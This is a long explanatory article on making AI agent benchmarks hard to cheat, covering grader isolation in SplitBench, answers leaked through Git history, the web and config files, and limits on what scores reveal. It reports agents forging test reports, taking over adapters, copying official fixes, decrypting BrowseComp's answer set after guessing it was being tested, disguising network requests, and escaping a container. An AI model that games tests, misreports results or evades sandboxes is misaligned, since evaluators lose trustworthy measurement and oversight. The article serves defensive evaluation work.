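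In one ArchEval challenge, the agent submits a list of settings for an accelerator chip. The separation works well there because the submission is only data. In another, the agent submits a cache policy written in C++, which has to run inside the simulator that measures it, so the agent's code is no longer separate from the measuring program. The connector also can't stop an agent from exploiting a metric that fits the design goal badly. The benchmark's designers check the logs for that afterwards.

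Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation framework, runs its scorers on the host machine, outside the agent's sandbox. The expected answer can stay on the host if the scorer only has to read the agent's output. But a scorer that has to run the agent's code typically does so in the sandbox where the agent worked, which still contains the files, tools and processes the agent left. The strength of the separation therefore depends on how users write the scorer.

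The newest of these options is Harbor's Rewardkit Worker, which its developers proposed in October 2026 after an audit of Terminal-Bench's tests. A grader can use it to run submitted code under an unprivileged account inside the grading container, on the principle that submitted code shouldn't report its own result. The expected answers are still in that container, protected by file permissions. Each task's author decides whether to use the Worker and what to trust. If the author trusts the submitted program's exit code, for example, the program can still report its own success.

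| Design | Where the answers are while the agent works | Where they are while its code runs in grading | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| File permissions | In the agent's container, behind permissions | In the same container | METR's Task Standard |
| Withhold, then restore | Elsewhere | In the container the agent used | Harbor's basic mode |
| Withhold, then restore in a clean copy | Elsewhere | In the same project as the submitted code | CraftBench-UE |
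| Separate grading container | Elsewhere | In the same container as the submitted code | Harbor's separate mode |
| Grader outside both environments | Elsewhere | Elsewhere | SplitBench |

The order is approximate because operators can combine these designs. The Worker, for instance, adds file permissions to a separate container. But only the design in the last row keeps the answers away from the agent's code the whole time.

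### One slice through SplitBench

SplitBench, published by Houlamy and colleagues in November 2026, separates the agent, the tests and the expected answers in a framework that existing benchmarks can move to. Earlier work had used parts of this idea. For programming contests, Mareš recommended a narrow interface between trusted graders and submissions. MirrorCode, a benchmark in which agents rebuild programs from their behaviour, compares outputs outside the agent's containers. SplitBench handles the ABS task in seven steps.

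1. The agent works on the interpreter in the agent environment. It can reach its model provider through a relay that holds the login key, plus any websites the task allows.
2. After the agent environment has stopped, SplitBench compares the files in the repository with the originals. The changed files form the candidate. Test files and compiled leftovers stay behind, and so does anything outside the repository.
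3. SplitBench copies the candidate onto a fresh copy of the original image, where a setup step builds the modified interpreter.
4. The grader releases a challenge, which is a list of expressions such as `"abcdef"[::2]` without their values. In the evaluation environment, a small program called the adapter runs the interpreter on each one.
5. The adapter returns whatever came out, such as the string `"ace"` or an error message, without checking it. SplitBench also collects any output files that the task declares.
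6. SplitBench checks that the returned material has the permitted form and size.
7. The grader, which Houlamy and colleagues call the Oracle, compares the returned values with the expected ones and decides whether the attempt passes.

The original test both ran the expression and checked the result. In SplitBench, the adapter runs the expression and the grader checks the result. The 12 original ABS tests, with 109 inputs, become four cases, each a group of tests that the benchmark already ran together. Converting this one task takes about 300 lines of adapter code and 259 lines of grader code. That is a fair amount to write by hand, so Houlamy and colleagues gave the job to AI agents.

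A task that only asks for a file, such as `chess-best-move`, skips steps 3 to 5. The grader reads the captured file within a size limit and never runs anything from it.

### What each side can see

SplitBench sorts a task's material into three classes according to where it is visible. The agent environment contains only public material, such as the instructions and the original repository. Evaluation inputs, such as the adapter and the setup script, appear only in the evaluation environment. Hidden material, which consists of the expected answers and any unreleased cases, never leaves the trusted side.

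The candidate receives the expressions in its current challenge because it has to evaluate them. It can't pass them on, since the agent has already stopped, the evaluation environment has no network, and SplitBench destroys that environment when the case ends.

Each task's author writes the grader as two functions. The first, `plan`, reads the hidden data and prepares the cases. Each case pairs a challenge, which goes to the evaluation environment, with a context, which holds the expected values and stays outside that environment. For the ABS task, `plan` puts `"abcdef"[::2]` in the challenge and `"ace"` in the context. The second function, `judge`, compares what the environment returns with the context and reports a pass or a failure.

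This follows Kerckhoffs's principle. The code of both functions can be public because all the expected answers are in the data that `plan` reads. Where a benchmark's own tests use random inputs, `plan` generates them from the operator's secret seed. The ABS tests always use the same 109 inputs, so the seed adds no protection in that task, and security depends entirely on keeping the data hidden.

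This division also lets an auditor with the hidden data recompute a verdict later without rerunning the agent or its code, because SplitBench stores what each case returned and `judge` always gives the same result for the same input.

### Evidence from an untrusted environment

The adapter runs where the agent's code runs, so hostile code could take it over and send back anything. A report that only had to confirm that all 109 inputs had passed would be trivial to forge. Because the grader requires the actual values, a forged report has to contain `"ace"` for one expression, `"fedcba"` for the reversed string, the right error message for a step of zero, and so on. For a well-tested task, producing all of that without the answers amounts to solving the task.

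Hostile code can also attack the grader through the report. Houlamy and colleagues found such a flaw in one of their own conversions. The grader used a number from the report to decide how much memory to reserve, so a candidate could have exhausted the host machine's memory by reporting a huge number. The researchers then set a memory limit for every grader.

SplitBench therefore requires each report to be a single value in JSON, a plain text format for structured data. The value has to stay under a size limit and match a fixed list of permitted fields, each with its own bounds. The report doesn't include which case it belongs to, because SplitBench started that case's environment and already has that information. A crash, a timeout or a malformed report counts as a failed case, so an agent gains nothing by causing one. If the container software itself fails, the attempt is invalid and has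 no verdict.

SplitBench runs every case that uses the agent's code in a fresh evaluation environment. It builds the interpreter once, saves the result, and starts each case from its own copy. The build step receives no challenge, so it can't pass information about one case to another. In `polyglot-c-py`, the Python side now runs in a separate environment from the C side, with no compiled program to replace.

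### Moving two benchmarks over

To see whether existing tasks fit this design, Houlamy and colleagues tried to convert every task in Terminal-Bench 2.0 and DeepSWE v1.1. One Claude Opus 5.5 agent rewrote each task's grading, and a second agent reviewed the result by looking for ways to break it. The two repeated this until the reviewer approved. This process converted 180 of the 202 tasks (68 of 89 from Terminal-Bench and 112 of 113 from DeepSWE). At public prices, the median cost was about $10 per task and the total about $3,000, not counting the agents that coordinated the work or later repairs when the conversion rules changed.

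The review was worthwhile. The reviewer found something to fix in 173 of the 180 conversions and at least one security problem in 67 tasks.

Each conversion also had to pass a set of trials before Houlamy and colleagues admitted it. The benchmark's own solution had to pass, and an unchanged project had to fail. Plausible but wrong solutions had to get the same verdict that the benchmark's original grader gave them. Finally, the converting agent wrote 429 attacks meant to tamper with the grading. The original graders accepted 230 of them, and SplitBench accepted none.

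The zero is weaker evidence than it looks, because a conversion was admitted only if it rejected the attacks, and the agents would have repaired any that didn't. The figure for the original graders had no such condition, and it shows that more than half of a set of tailored attacks worked on two widely used benchmarks. One of the 230 passed Terminal-Bench's `fix-code-vulnerability` by deleting the vulnerable file. Terminal-Bench's current instructions use version 4.1.0, and Houlamy and colleagues note that the latest version has a hardened grader, so the count describes the older tasks.

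A secure grader is of little use if it changes what the tasks measure. As a check, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT 6.1 Sol each attempted all the converted tasks twice with the original setup and twice under SplitBench, and the original grader and the secure one then judged the same files. The graders agreed on 1,356 of 1,374 comparisons (98.7%) across 175 tasks.

Houlamy and colleagues traced the 18 disagreements. In 12, the agent had changed the tests to suit its own code or added tests that didn't compile. The original grader ran the agent's test files, while SplitBench ran the benchmark's own. Another five were the DeepSWE attempts in which the original grader had counted crashed tests as passes. The last was a candidate that passed or failed depending on timing. None came from a conversion error, although two conversions wrongly refused files from seven attempts, and those attempts are missing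 from the comparison.

The tasks also stayed about as hard. Sonnet passed 121 and 120 tasks in its two runs with the original setup, and 118 and 125 under SplitBench. GPT passed 142 in both original runs, and 140 and 134 under SplitBench. The drop to 134 could be chance, but SplitBench also removes the provider's web search and any software the agent installs outside the task's files, which may occasionally make an agent fail a task it would otherwise pass.

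Two graders can agree almost perfectly on agents that mostly try to do the work and still differ greatly when an agent attacks the graders.

### Agents told to attack

For that, Houlamy and colleagues used their AI attacker, a Claude Opus 5.5 agent. It tried every task twice, once knowing only SplitBench's general design and once with access to the adapter and the grading code. It never had access to the hidden data. The model's safeguards stopped 53 of the 360 attempts. SplitBench rejected 117 of the 139 completed attempts in which the agent knew only the design (84%) and 126 of the 168 in which it had the code (75%).

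| Cause of the pass | Limited knowledge | With the grading code |
|---|---|---|
| Flaw in SplitBench | 0 | 0 |
| Error in the conversion | 1 | 1 |
| Weak tests in the original task | 14 | 33 |
| Faked implementation | 0 | 3 |
| Public answers only | 7 | 5 |
| Total | 22 | 42 |

Weak tests account for 47 of the 64 passes. In two image-rendering tasks, the similarity check accepted a one-pixel picture. In two DeepSWE tasks that asked for a new feature in a Go interpreter, the attacker's program used the Go compiler installed on the same image to do the work. Houlamy and colleagues also ran the 47 submissions through the original graders, and 40 passed. The other seven failed for reasons unrelated to the attack, such as a missing server. These weaknesses existed before SplitBench, which didn't remove them.

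Both conversion errors got past the reviewing agent. The converted `pypi-server` task never checked the server that the agent under evaluation was supposed to set up. The other error was the comment in the `chess-best-move` grading code that gave away an expected answer. Houlamy and colleagues recommend that a person review every conversion if the benchmark's operator doesn't run an attack campaign like theirs, since a careful reader would have caught both errors.

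The three faked implementations show that the difficulty of forging a result depends on the kind of answer the grader checks for. An attacker has far less to get right when the expected answer is "rejected" than when it is 109 different values. In `fix-code-vulnerability`, the agent had to make a library reject certain dangerous inputs. The attacker left the library unchanged and took over the adapter, which then looked for the dangerous character itself and reported a rejection. In a networking task, the attacker's code wrote the whole report, since outcomes such as an error or a blocked call could be worked out from the task and the grading code. In the third case, the attacker passed the calls for new statistical functions to another library that already had them.

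No attempt succeeded through a flaw in SplitBench itself, but the test was limited. The instructions ruled out escaping the container and attacking the relay, the network proxy or the host machine, because the model's safeguards otherwise stopped the attacker. Houlamy and colleagues reviewed the relay code, the proxy code and the container settings themselves, but the attacker didn't test them. The test also used only one model, with one attempt per task and level of knowledge, while a determined cheat could try many times.

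They also had the attacker target the original graders. Safeguards intervened in 264 of 360 attempts, so the 96 that finished are a small and probably atypical sample. Of those 96, 71 passed without solving the task, and SplitBench rejected 55 of them when it graded the same files. The 16 that passed both graders relied on weak tests or public answers.

### What separation leaves unsolved

Isolating a test from the agent doesn't ensure that the test measures the right behavior. One CraftBench-UE task asks for a character that falls more slowly while using up a resource called Power, and falls normally once the Power is gone. In seven submissions that passed the checks on their saved files, the ability switched on, and in six of those it used Power, but the character never glided properly. A test that checked only whether Power went down could have passed those six broken features, even if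 it was well hidden from the agent. CraftBench-UE caught them because its tests also measure the fall.

A grader outside the evaluation environment can also check only what the candidate returns, not how the agent arrived at it. Suppose an agent must repair a sorting function, and it instead adds a new function that replaces the old one. The attempt passes if the output is sorted. Sometimes that's fine, since a user may not care how the list was sorted. When the method matters, the task author can write stricter tests, or a person can read the submitted code and the record of the run. SplitBench keeps its own log of every request to the model for such reviews, but the log doesn't affect the verdict.

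In 87 of its 112 DeepSWE conversions, SplitBench still relies on the test program in the agent's environment to report the results of regression tests, which check that the agent hasn't broken existing features. A task can have thousands of these tests, and converting each one would have taken a lot of work. An agent can't pass just by forging the report, because the grader still checks the new feature by value. But it could add the feature, break an existing one and forge the report to hide the damage.

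All these boundaries also depend on the container software working. Containers on one machine share the host's kernel, the core of its operating system, and SplitBench's grader runs on that same host. In the July 2026 incident, OpenAI's agents used a known flaw in the Linux kernel to escape a container and gain full control of the host. An agent that did this during a SplitBench run could read the expected answers. Operators can lower the risk by keeping the kernel patched or by giving each environment its own small virtual machine, which SplitBench's design allows.

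A stronger sandbox wouldn't replace the separation. The program swap in `polyglot-c-py` and the forged SWE-bench reports used only access that the benchmark had granted, so both attacks would work just as well in a virtual machine that held the same tests and submission together.

SplitBench carries files from one environment to another, so it can't yet grade a task whose result is a running service. Harbor's separate container has the same limitation. Of the 22 tasks that Houlamy and colleagues couldn't convert, 14 conflicted with the design: three ended in a running process, five needed special privileges or system paths, four set a speed target, and two had results outside any set of files that SplitBench could capture. Speed targets are a problem because the agent's code controls the environment where speed would be measured. The other eight couldn't be converted for practical reasons,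 such as size or a reference solution that didn't pass its own tests.

All 14 came from Terminal-Bench, which is meant to test setting up and running systems, among other things. A task author can sometimes ask for a start-up script instead of a running server and let the grader start it, but an agent could then pass without getting the server to run. A score on the 68 converted tasks is harder to fake than a score on the original 89, but it covers less of the work.

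## Answers left in task files and on the internet

SplitBench keeps the grader's copy of an expected answer away from the agent, but other copies exist for many tasks. Benchmark builders often start from a real bug that a software project has already fixed. They give the agent the code from before the fix and grade its work with the tests the project's developers wrote for the fix. By then the fix has usually been public for months or years. An agent that finds the fix can submit it and pass, no matter how well the operator has sealed the grader.

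*On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (Le, Shi and Xing, 2026) describes three runs in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 was supposed to repair a security bug but found an existing answer instead. It found one answer in the project's version history, one through the benchmark's configuration file and one on the web.

### Version history

Most software projects use Git, a program that stores every past version of the code and a note on each change. When a benchmark builder copies a project and resets it to the version before the fix, the copy usually still contains the later versions. The agent can then search for the fix inside its own container, without network access.

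Poolside, a company that trains coding models, noticed this problem when a score rose too fast. Adams, Patankar and Martin (2026) report in *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* that the company's Laguna M.1 model improved by 20% over a weekend on SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench. Its score of about 64% would have put it first on the leaderboard, ahead of much bigger models, but no other benchmark showed a similar jump. The model was being trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, and it was reading the official fixes in the leftover Git history. A leak does more harm during training than in a published score, because rewarding the model for copying makes it more likely to copy again.

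Estimates of how often this happens vary. According to VentureBeat, Datacurve, the company behind DeepSWE, found that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 had read the answer in more than 12% of the SWE-Bench Pro runs it reviewed, while most models ignored the history. *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, by Jain at the coding-tool company Cursor, reports 9% for Claude Opus 4.8 at its highest effort setting. *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) instead measured the effect on scores, and found inflation of up to 6.9% for the affected models. Inflation should be smaller than the copying rate, since agents also copy fixes they could have written themselves.

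The remedy is to delete the history and start a new one that contains only the version with the bug. Cursor does this before the agent starts and restores the original history for grading, in case the tests need it. Epoch AI deletes only the history after the bug report, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

The milder version can leave an answer behind. Le and colleagues describe a run in which the agent had to repair a library that strips malicious code from web pages. The bug report mentioned that an old bug had returned, so the agent looked up the original fix, as any engineer would, and found almost exactly the change it needed. Deleting everything prevents this, but it also removes a normal source of information about why the code is written as it is.

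Some evaluators leave the history in place and forbid the commands that read it. *Yet Even Less Is Even Better For Agentic, Reasoning, and Coding LLMs* describes a 2026 evaluation that blocks two such commands where the agent's settings allow it. Where they don't, the evaluation counts a successful run as a failure if its transcript contains either command. This rule also rejects runs in which the agent read the history for an innocent reason. Deleting the history avoids that problem.

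Of the 13 benchmarks and datasets that Le and colleagues surveyed, ten come with a code repository, and six of those keep the repository's full history. Another, PatchAgent, deletes the history from the copy that receives the agent's changes but leaves it in the copy the agent reads.

### Configuration files and installed software

An early version of Le and colleagues' harness ran the agent with administrator rights and told it to consult a folder of notes on building and testing the project. The same folder contained the grader's configuration file, which gave the location of the official fix. When the researchers recreated this setup for a bug in the programming language PHP, the agent's first six actions all accessed that folder, and its changes to the code were identical to the official fix.

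The configuration file also contained the fix's identifier and a link to the bug report, so an agent with web access could have looked up the fix even if the fix itself had been hidden. Le and colleagues now copy only what the agent needs into a separate folder, with references to the fix removed, and attach the full folder only where the grader runs. Removing these references still depends on someone noticing that a harmless-looking identifier gives away the answer.

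Installed software can contain the fix too. Jain describes a task based on a 2019 bug in jq, a small data-processing program. The benchmark's container came with a newer release of jq, so the bug did not appear when the agent tried to reproduce it. The agent concluded that somebody had already fixed the bug and started looking for the fix.

An operator can partly prevent this by pinning packages, which means fixing the exact version of every piece of software in the container. Pinning only controls what the agent starts with. If the agent can reach a package registry (a public store of downloadable software), it can download a different version, which for many languages includes the source code. The operator therefore also has to block other releases of the project under test at the registry.

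### Fixes on the web

An agent can often find the official fix for a bug in a public project with a single web search. In Le and colleagues' third run, the agent read the bug report, then made four web requests in a row, the last of which fetched the fix. It later cited the page in its summary of the work.

Cursor measured how much such lookups matter. An AI auditor read all 731 runs of Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro without access to the pass/fail results. In 57% of them, the agent had found the fix on the web and reproduced it nearly word for word. Cursor then repeated the tests in a strict harness, with the Git history removed and network access blocked except for package downloads. It did the same for SWE-bench Multilingual, which covers several programming languages.

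| Benchmark | Model | Standard harness | Strict harness | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Opus 4.8 (max) | 87.1% | 73.0% | 14.1 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Composer 2.5 | 74.7% | 54.0% | 20.7 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Opus 4.8 (max) | 91.2% | 82.0% | 9.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Composer 2.5 | 79.2% | 71.6% | 7.5 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | GPT-5.4 (xhigh) | 79.0% | 75.2% | 3.8 |
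| SWE-bench Multilingual | Opus 4.6 (max) | 76.3% | 76.1% | 0.3 |

Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, ranked ninth of 18 model configurations on SWE-bench Multilingual in the standard harness and last in the strict one.

Composer lost more than Opus 4.8 on SWE-Bench Pro, but it also had more failures that copying could turn into passes. If copying caused the whole difference between harnesses, the formula for agents A and B implies that Composer turned 45% of its failures into passes and Opus 52%, so Composer's larger loss doesn't show that it copied more readily. These figures are rough because the strict harness also removes legitimate uses of the web, and Jain treats the difference only as a proxy.

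The audit also shows that counting every copied pass as a failure would be misleading. Opus 4.8 had retrieved the fix in 63% of its passes, so that rule would have cut its score from 87% to about 32%. It scored 73% without access to the fixes, so it could evidently solve most of the tasks on which it had copied.

Dan, Da and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, found something similar while repairing the benchmark. One leading model had copied solutions from GitHub, where most of these projects keep their code, on 351 tasks it passed. With GitHub blocked, it still passed 237 of them.

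Jain concludes that newer models do this far more than older ones, though the gaps were generally smaller for GPT models. That trend may not have continued, because when Dan and colleagues left the network open for Claude Opus 5, which is newer than any model in Cursor's audit, only 32 of 642 runs contacted a code-hosting site, and 25 downloaded the project in question. The two studies used different harnesses and counted different things. Jain also notes that telling a model to keep working without stopping led to more attempts, so an operator can't assume that either rate will hold for the next model or prompt.

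### Copies of the benchmark itself

An agent that searches the web can also find the benchmark's questions with their answers. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025), from the data company Scale AI, named this problem in *Search-Time Data Contamination* after noticing that search agents were retrieving pages from Hugging Face, which hosts datasets. They ran three agents from the search company Perplexity on three benchmarks and flagged a question when an agent retrieved a Hugging Face page with the benchmark's name in its address. They flagged about 3.4% of questions on Humanity's Last Exam (a collection of 2,500 expert-written questions), 2 to 4% on GPQA and about 1% on SimpleQA.

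Agents did better on the flagged questions in Humanity's Last Exam, but those questions might have been easier. To check, Han and colleagues blocked Hugging Face and asked the flagged questions again. Accuracy fell by about 15%, which is strong evidence that the copies had helped. So few questions were involved that the effect on the overall Humanity's Last Exam score is at most about half a percentage point.

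The real effect could be larger, because the check covered only one website. Limiting the search to pages from before each benchmark's release also lowered scores on Humanity's Last Exam and SimpleQA. That drop may come partly from losing other copies of the answers and partly from losing useful newer pages.

Restricting access to the original dataset doesn't stop answers from spreading online. Humanity's Last Exam and GPQA had restricted access to theirs, but other people had uploaded open copies. Some had removed the canary string, a random marker that helps developers keep test data out of training.

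A suspicious web address in an agent's search results doesn't prove that the agent benefited. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, tested an agent on six sets of medical questions. On two of the six, it did worse on questions for which its search had returned addresses linked to benchmarks or exam sites. On MedQA, the agent retrieved a page containing the answer only 39 times, but its provisional answer was right 8% of the time before retrieval and 90% of the time on the next turn. The researchers estimated that scores were inflated by up to 4% overall.

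They also found that Gemini Deep Research visited pages containing both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without, so this exposure can't have added much to its score. On a harder benchmark, the same exposure could have added far more.

*Agent2World* (2025) compared everything its search agent had retrieved with the reference solutions and found no shared run of ten words on any of three benchmarks. This rules out literal copying, but the agent could still have retrieved a reworded solution.

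### BrowseComp's encrypted answers

BrowseComp is a set of 1,266 questions whose answers are hard to find on the web. The official release encrypts the answers so that an ordinary search won't reveal them. In 2026 Anthropic reported that some questions and answers had leaked in plain text, for example in the appendices of academic papers, and that Claude Opus 4.6 had also accessed the encrypted set. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the model began to suspect that its question came from a test and worked out which one. It then found the encrypted answers, found the key in the benchmark's public code, and decrypted the whole set.

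If a benchmark encrypts its answers but publishes the key, anyone who can follow the published code can read them, including a capable coding agent. Kerckhoffs's principle allows an evaluator to publish the encryption method, but only if the key stays secret. Publishing the key does let anyone run the benchmark without asking its publisher, and the encryption still prevents accidents, such as a developer unknowingly training on a readable answer sheet. To stop an agent that looks for the answers, the operator has to keep the key or the answers somewhere the agent can't reach.

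Neither kind of leak changed the score much. According to a correction to Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6, better detection flagged 11 unintended solutions in the multi-agent test, most of which came from plain-text copies rather than decryption. After Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran those questions, 8 of the 11 answers were still correct, and the score fell from 86.81% to 86.57%. In the single-agent test, Anthropic marked three newly flagged answers wrong without rerunning them. That may be slightly too harsh, since the multi-agent system got most of its flagged questions right when they were rerun.

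### Restricting the network

An agent with a command line can download web pages directly even when its search tool is switched off, so the block has to apply to the container's whole network connection. None of the 13 benchmarks and datasets in Le and colleagues' survey enforced such a block.

Blocking known sites leaves too many others open. When Poolside blocked GitHub, its agents looked in web archives, package registries and Bitbucket, another code-hosting site. An allowlist instead names the few destinations the agent may reach and blocks the rest. In SWE-Bench Pro V2, the agent's container can reach only the server that runs the model while the agent works. In one run, Gemini disguised a request for a software package as traffic to that server, and the harness refused it.

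Even a very short allowlist can let an agent reach the answer. Many model providers run web search on their own servers, so an agent could search the web even when its container connects only to the model. Dan and colleagues therefore turned those search tools off, and SplitBench removes them too.

An approved site can also contain answers among its useful pages, and whether it does depends on the benchmark. Valyu, a search agent in the medical study, seems to rely on selected sources such as PubMed, a database of biomedical research. It found no answers to the 100 MedQA questions, but it had a leakage rate of 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from PubMed articles.

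An operator who has to allow such a site can add a proxy that checks each request instead of only its destination. The proxy could let the agent download one version of a package but block the next version, which contains the fix. Cursor's strict harness uses a proxy that permits only package downloads from approved registries, and Jain calls this a best-effort control. Web traffic is normally encrypted, so a proxy can't see which page the agent requests unless the operator configures it to decrypt the traffic. The proxy also needs rules for each task, and whoever writes them has to know where copies of the answer are.

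Agents may react to a closed network in unexpected ways. In SWE-Bench Pro V2, some agents that couldn't download a software component made a fake one outside the code they were supposed to submit. Their work passed in their own containers but failed in a clean one because the fake component was missing there.

Dan and colleagues reopen the network for grading because 32 tasks need to download something at that point. The agent has stopped by then, but the code it submitted runs with an open connection. An auditor can at least check that code for suspicious requests.

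### What a closed network costs

Programmers routinely search the web, read other projects' code and look up documentation. An agent without internet access can't do any of this, so its score is a less reliable guide to how it would perform in a normal job. Without search, there may be little left to test in a search agent. Perplexity's Deep Research agent scored about three times as high on Humanity's Last Exam with search as without it, and leaked copies of the exam on Hugging Face explain only a small part of the difference.

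Some tasks can't run offline. Adams and colleagues mention a Terminal-Bench task in which the agent has to download a video from YouTube. Blocking GitHub interfered with setting up agents and running tests, and it kept agents from reading the source code of their project's dependencies. Bug reports often include links and images that an offline agent can't open.

Sometimes it isn't clear whether a lookup is cheating. In another Terminal-Bench task, Poolside's agent had to reproduce a program that renders images. It found a well-known small program of the same kind on its author's website and used it as inspiration without copying it. Finding a similar solved problem is a useful engineering skill, and closing off the network prevents that as well as copying.

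Poolside also tried leaving the web open and telling the agent not to look for solutions to the specific task, which reduced the cheating but didn't end it. The instruction at least makes clear what counts as cheating, so an operator can fairly penalise an agent that cheats anyway.

### Tasks without a public answer

An operator can avoid much of this trade-off by using tasks whose answers aren't public. Cursor prefers benchmarks built from private code because agents can then use the web as they would at work.

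Unpublished test inputs can catch an agent that copied leaked answers. If an agent found the ABS tests online and hard-coded `"ace"`, a new string would expose the hard-coding. But an agent that copied the official fix would still pass, because a correct fix passes any correct test.

The builder has to change the task to make a copied fix useless. *PatchBench* (2026) moves old security bugs into newer versions of the same projects, then alters the code so that the developers' original patch no longer works. An agent that finds the patch can't just paste it in, though it may still learn what was wrong and adapt the patch. According to Epoch AI, DeepSWE's builders write their tasks from scratch and never contribute the solutions to the projects. Writing new tasks takes more work than collecting old bugs, and it helps only as long as nobody publishes the solutions.

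New tasks also deal with memorised answers, which no network restriction can remove. The Decoder reports that the model MiniMax M2.5 still answered 44.5% of BrowseComp's questions when researchers took away all search tools. The researchers' own benchmark, LiveBrowseComp, keeps adding questions about events too recent for a model to have learned about in training.

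## What scores and error messages reveal

Even if an operator has completely isolated the grader and no copy of the answers exists online, the agent can still learn about the hidden tests by submitting work and looking at the result. Any result that depends on the tests contains some information about them, and an agent that can submit repeatedly can accumulate it.

### How much each reply can give away

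A reply with *N* possible values carries at most log₂ *N* bits of information. A pass/fail verdict carries at most one bit, and less if the agent could already guess the outcome. Separate pass/fail results for *m* tests carry at most *m* bits.

Take a task with 20 hidden tests and an agent that may submit ten times.

| What the agent sees after each submission | Possible replies | Most bits per submission | Most bits in ten submissions |
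|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Pass or fail overall | 2 | 1 | 10 |
| Number of tests passed | 21 | 4.4 | 44 |
| Result of every test | 1,048,576 | 20 | 200 |

The amount of information actually revealed is usually smaller. If the agent stops at its first pass, ten pass/fail verdicts have only 11 possible outcomes (a first pass on any of the ten submissions, or no pass at all), so they reveal at most about 3.5 bits. Reports that list every test's result also repeat information, since most results stay the same from one submission to the next.

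More detailed scores let an agent find the answers in fewer submissions. Suppose there are 20 tests, each with a yes/no answer, and the agent starts by guessing. If it sees a result for every test, it can correct its wrong guesses and score 100% on the second submission. If it sees only the number passed, it can change one answer at a time and learn nine answers in ten submissions. If it sees only a single pass or fail for the whole set, it has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of passing within ten submissions.

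The correct outputs in the ABS tests are strings and arrays, so a failed test doesn't reveal the right value by itself. The error message might, because test programs often print the expected value next to the actual one. A message such as `expected "ace", got "abc"` reveals the whole answer, even if the operator has isolated the file that contains it.

The bit count also limits how likely a score is to mislead. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) shows that if everything an analyst has seen fits into *k* bits, the chance of a misleading result rises by a factor of at most 2ᵏ. Suppose a submission written without feedback has a one-in-a-million chance of scoring far better than it deserves. After ten pass/fail verdicts, that chance is at most about one in a thousand. After 20 bits, which a single report on 20 tests can carry,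 the limit is above 100% and no longer guarantees anything.

### Scoring many submissions on the same hidden set

Benchmark scores are estimates. If the *n* hidden items are a random sample of the questions that someone could have asked, the score on them should be close to the accuracy on all such questions. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, give the standard bound for *k* submissions fixed in advance. The probability that any score is off by more than *ε* is at most

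2*k* × exp(−2*ε*²*n*)

With 4,000 hidden items, a single score is within 2.1 percentage points of its true value with 95% confidence. With 1,000 submissions, all the scores are within 3.6 points at the same confidence. The error grows roughly as √(log *k* / *n*) for *k* submissions and *n* hidden items, so scoring many submissions that were fixed in advance does little harm.

The bound fails once a submission depends on earlier scores. Blum and Hardt show this with an attack that submits random guesses, keeps those that score well, and combines them by majority vote. Each kept guess agrees with the hidden answers slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages. The resulting error grows on the order of √(*k* / *n*).

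The table gives approximate scores for 4,000 yes/no questions, when the true accuracy of every submission is 50%.

| Random guesses submitted | Score of the best single guess | Score of the combined vote |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 51% | 51% |
| 100 | 52% | 54% |
| 1,000 | 53% | 61% |

The vote contains no information about the subject, so it would score 50% on new questions. Rounding the scores slightly doesn't prevent the attack. Kaggle, a platform for prediction contests, rounded to five decimal places, but with 4,000 items the attack works even if the scores are accurate only to about 1.6 points.

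Reusing held-out data can inflate a score even when nobody intends an attack. In an experiment by Dwork and colleagues, a simulated analyst had 10,000 data points for building a classifier and another 10,000 held out for checking it. The labels were random, so no classifier could be expected to do better than 50% on new data. The analyst followed a common procedure, keeping the variables that seemed to predict the label in both sets. The finished classifier scored over 63% on the same held-out data.

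### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for contests with a public leaderboard, on which each team sees its best score so far. It works as follows:

1. The operator chooses a margin, for example one percentage point.
2. The Ladder scores each new submission on the hidden set.
3. If the score beats the team's best published score by more than the margin, the Ladder publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of the margin.
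4. Otherwise, it repeats the old best score.

With a margin of one point, a team whose published best is 70% will see 70% again if its next submission scores 70.6%, and 71% if it scores 71.4%. The published score can improve only about 100 times, no matter how often the team submits, so the whole history of replies takes relatively few bits to describe. Blum and Hardt use this to prove their guarantee.

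Blum and Hardt prove that, with high probability, the published score differs from the true score of the best submission so far by at most a constant times (log(*kn*) / *n*)^(1/3), where *k* is the number of submissions and *n* is the number of test items. With 4,000 items, going from 1,000 submissions to a million raises this expression only from 0.16 to 0.18. These values leave out the constant, so they show how slowly the error grows, not its exact size. Blum and Hardt also prove that no method can get the error below the order of √(log *k* / *n*).

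The proof holds for any strategy for choosing submissions, but it assumes that the hidden items are independent random draws and that each team uses one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that the amount of hidden data needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Parallel AI agent runs that can share their scores are effectively one team with many accounts, so the operator would have to run one Ladder for all the runs together.

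Blum and Hardt also offer a version that sets its own margin, based on how much the new submission's results vary from the previous best across items. Under their voting attack with 4,000 labels, it showed only a small bias, while the error of Kaggle's method grew rapidly. They applied it to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle contest on photo quality. The ranking hardly changed, and the few swaps among the top ten weren't statistically significant.

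The Ladder's drawback is that an agent can't tell a small improvement from a step backwards. An agent that makes progress through many small changes would get the same reply for most of them.

### The reusable holdout

The method of Dwork and colleagues, called Thresholdout, answers more kinds of question than the Ladder. The analyst has a training set to explore freely and can consult the hidden set (the holdout) only through the algorithm. For each question, such as a model's accuracy:

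1. Thresholdout calculates the value on both sets.
2. It compares the difference with a threshold, such as 0.04, plus some random noise.
3. If the difference is smaller, it returns the training value, so the analyst learns only that the two sets roughly agree.
4. If the difference is larger, it returns the holdout value with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
5. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

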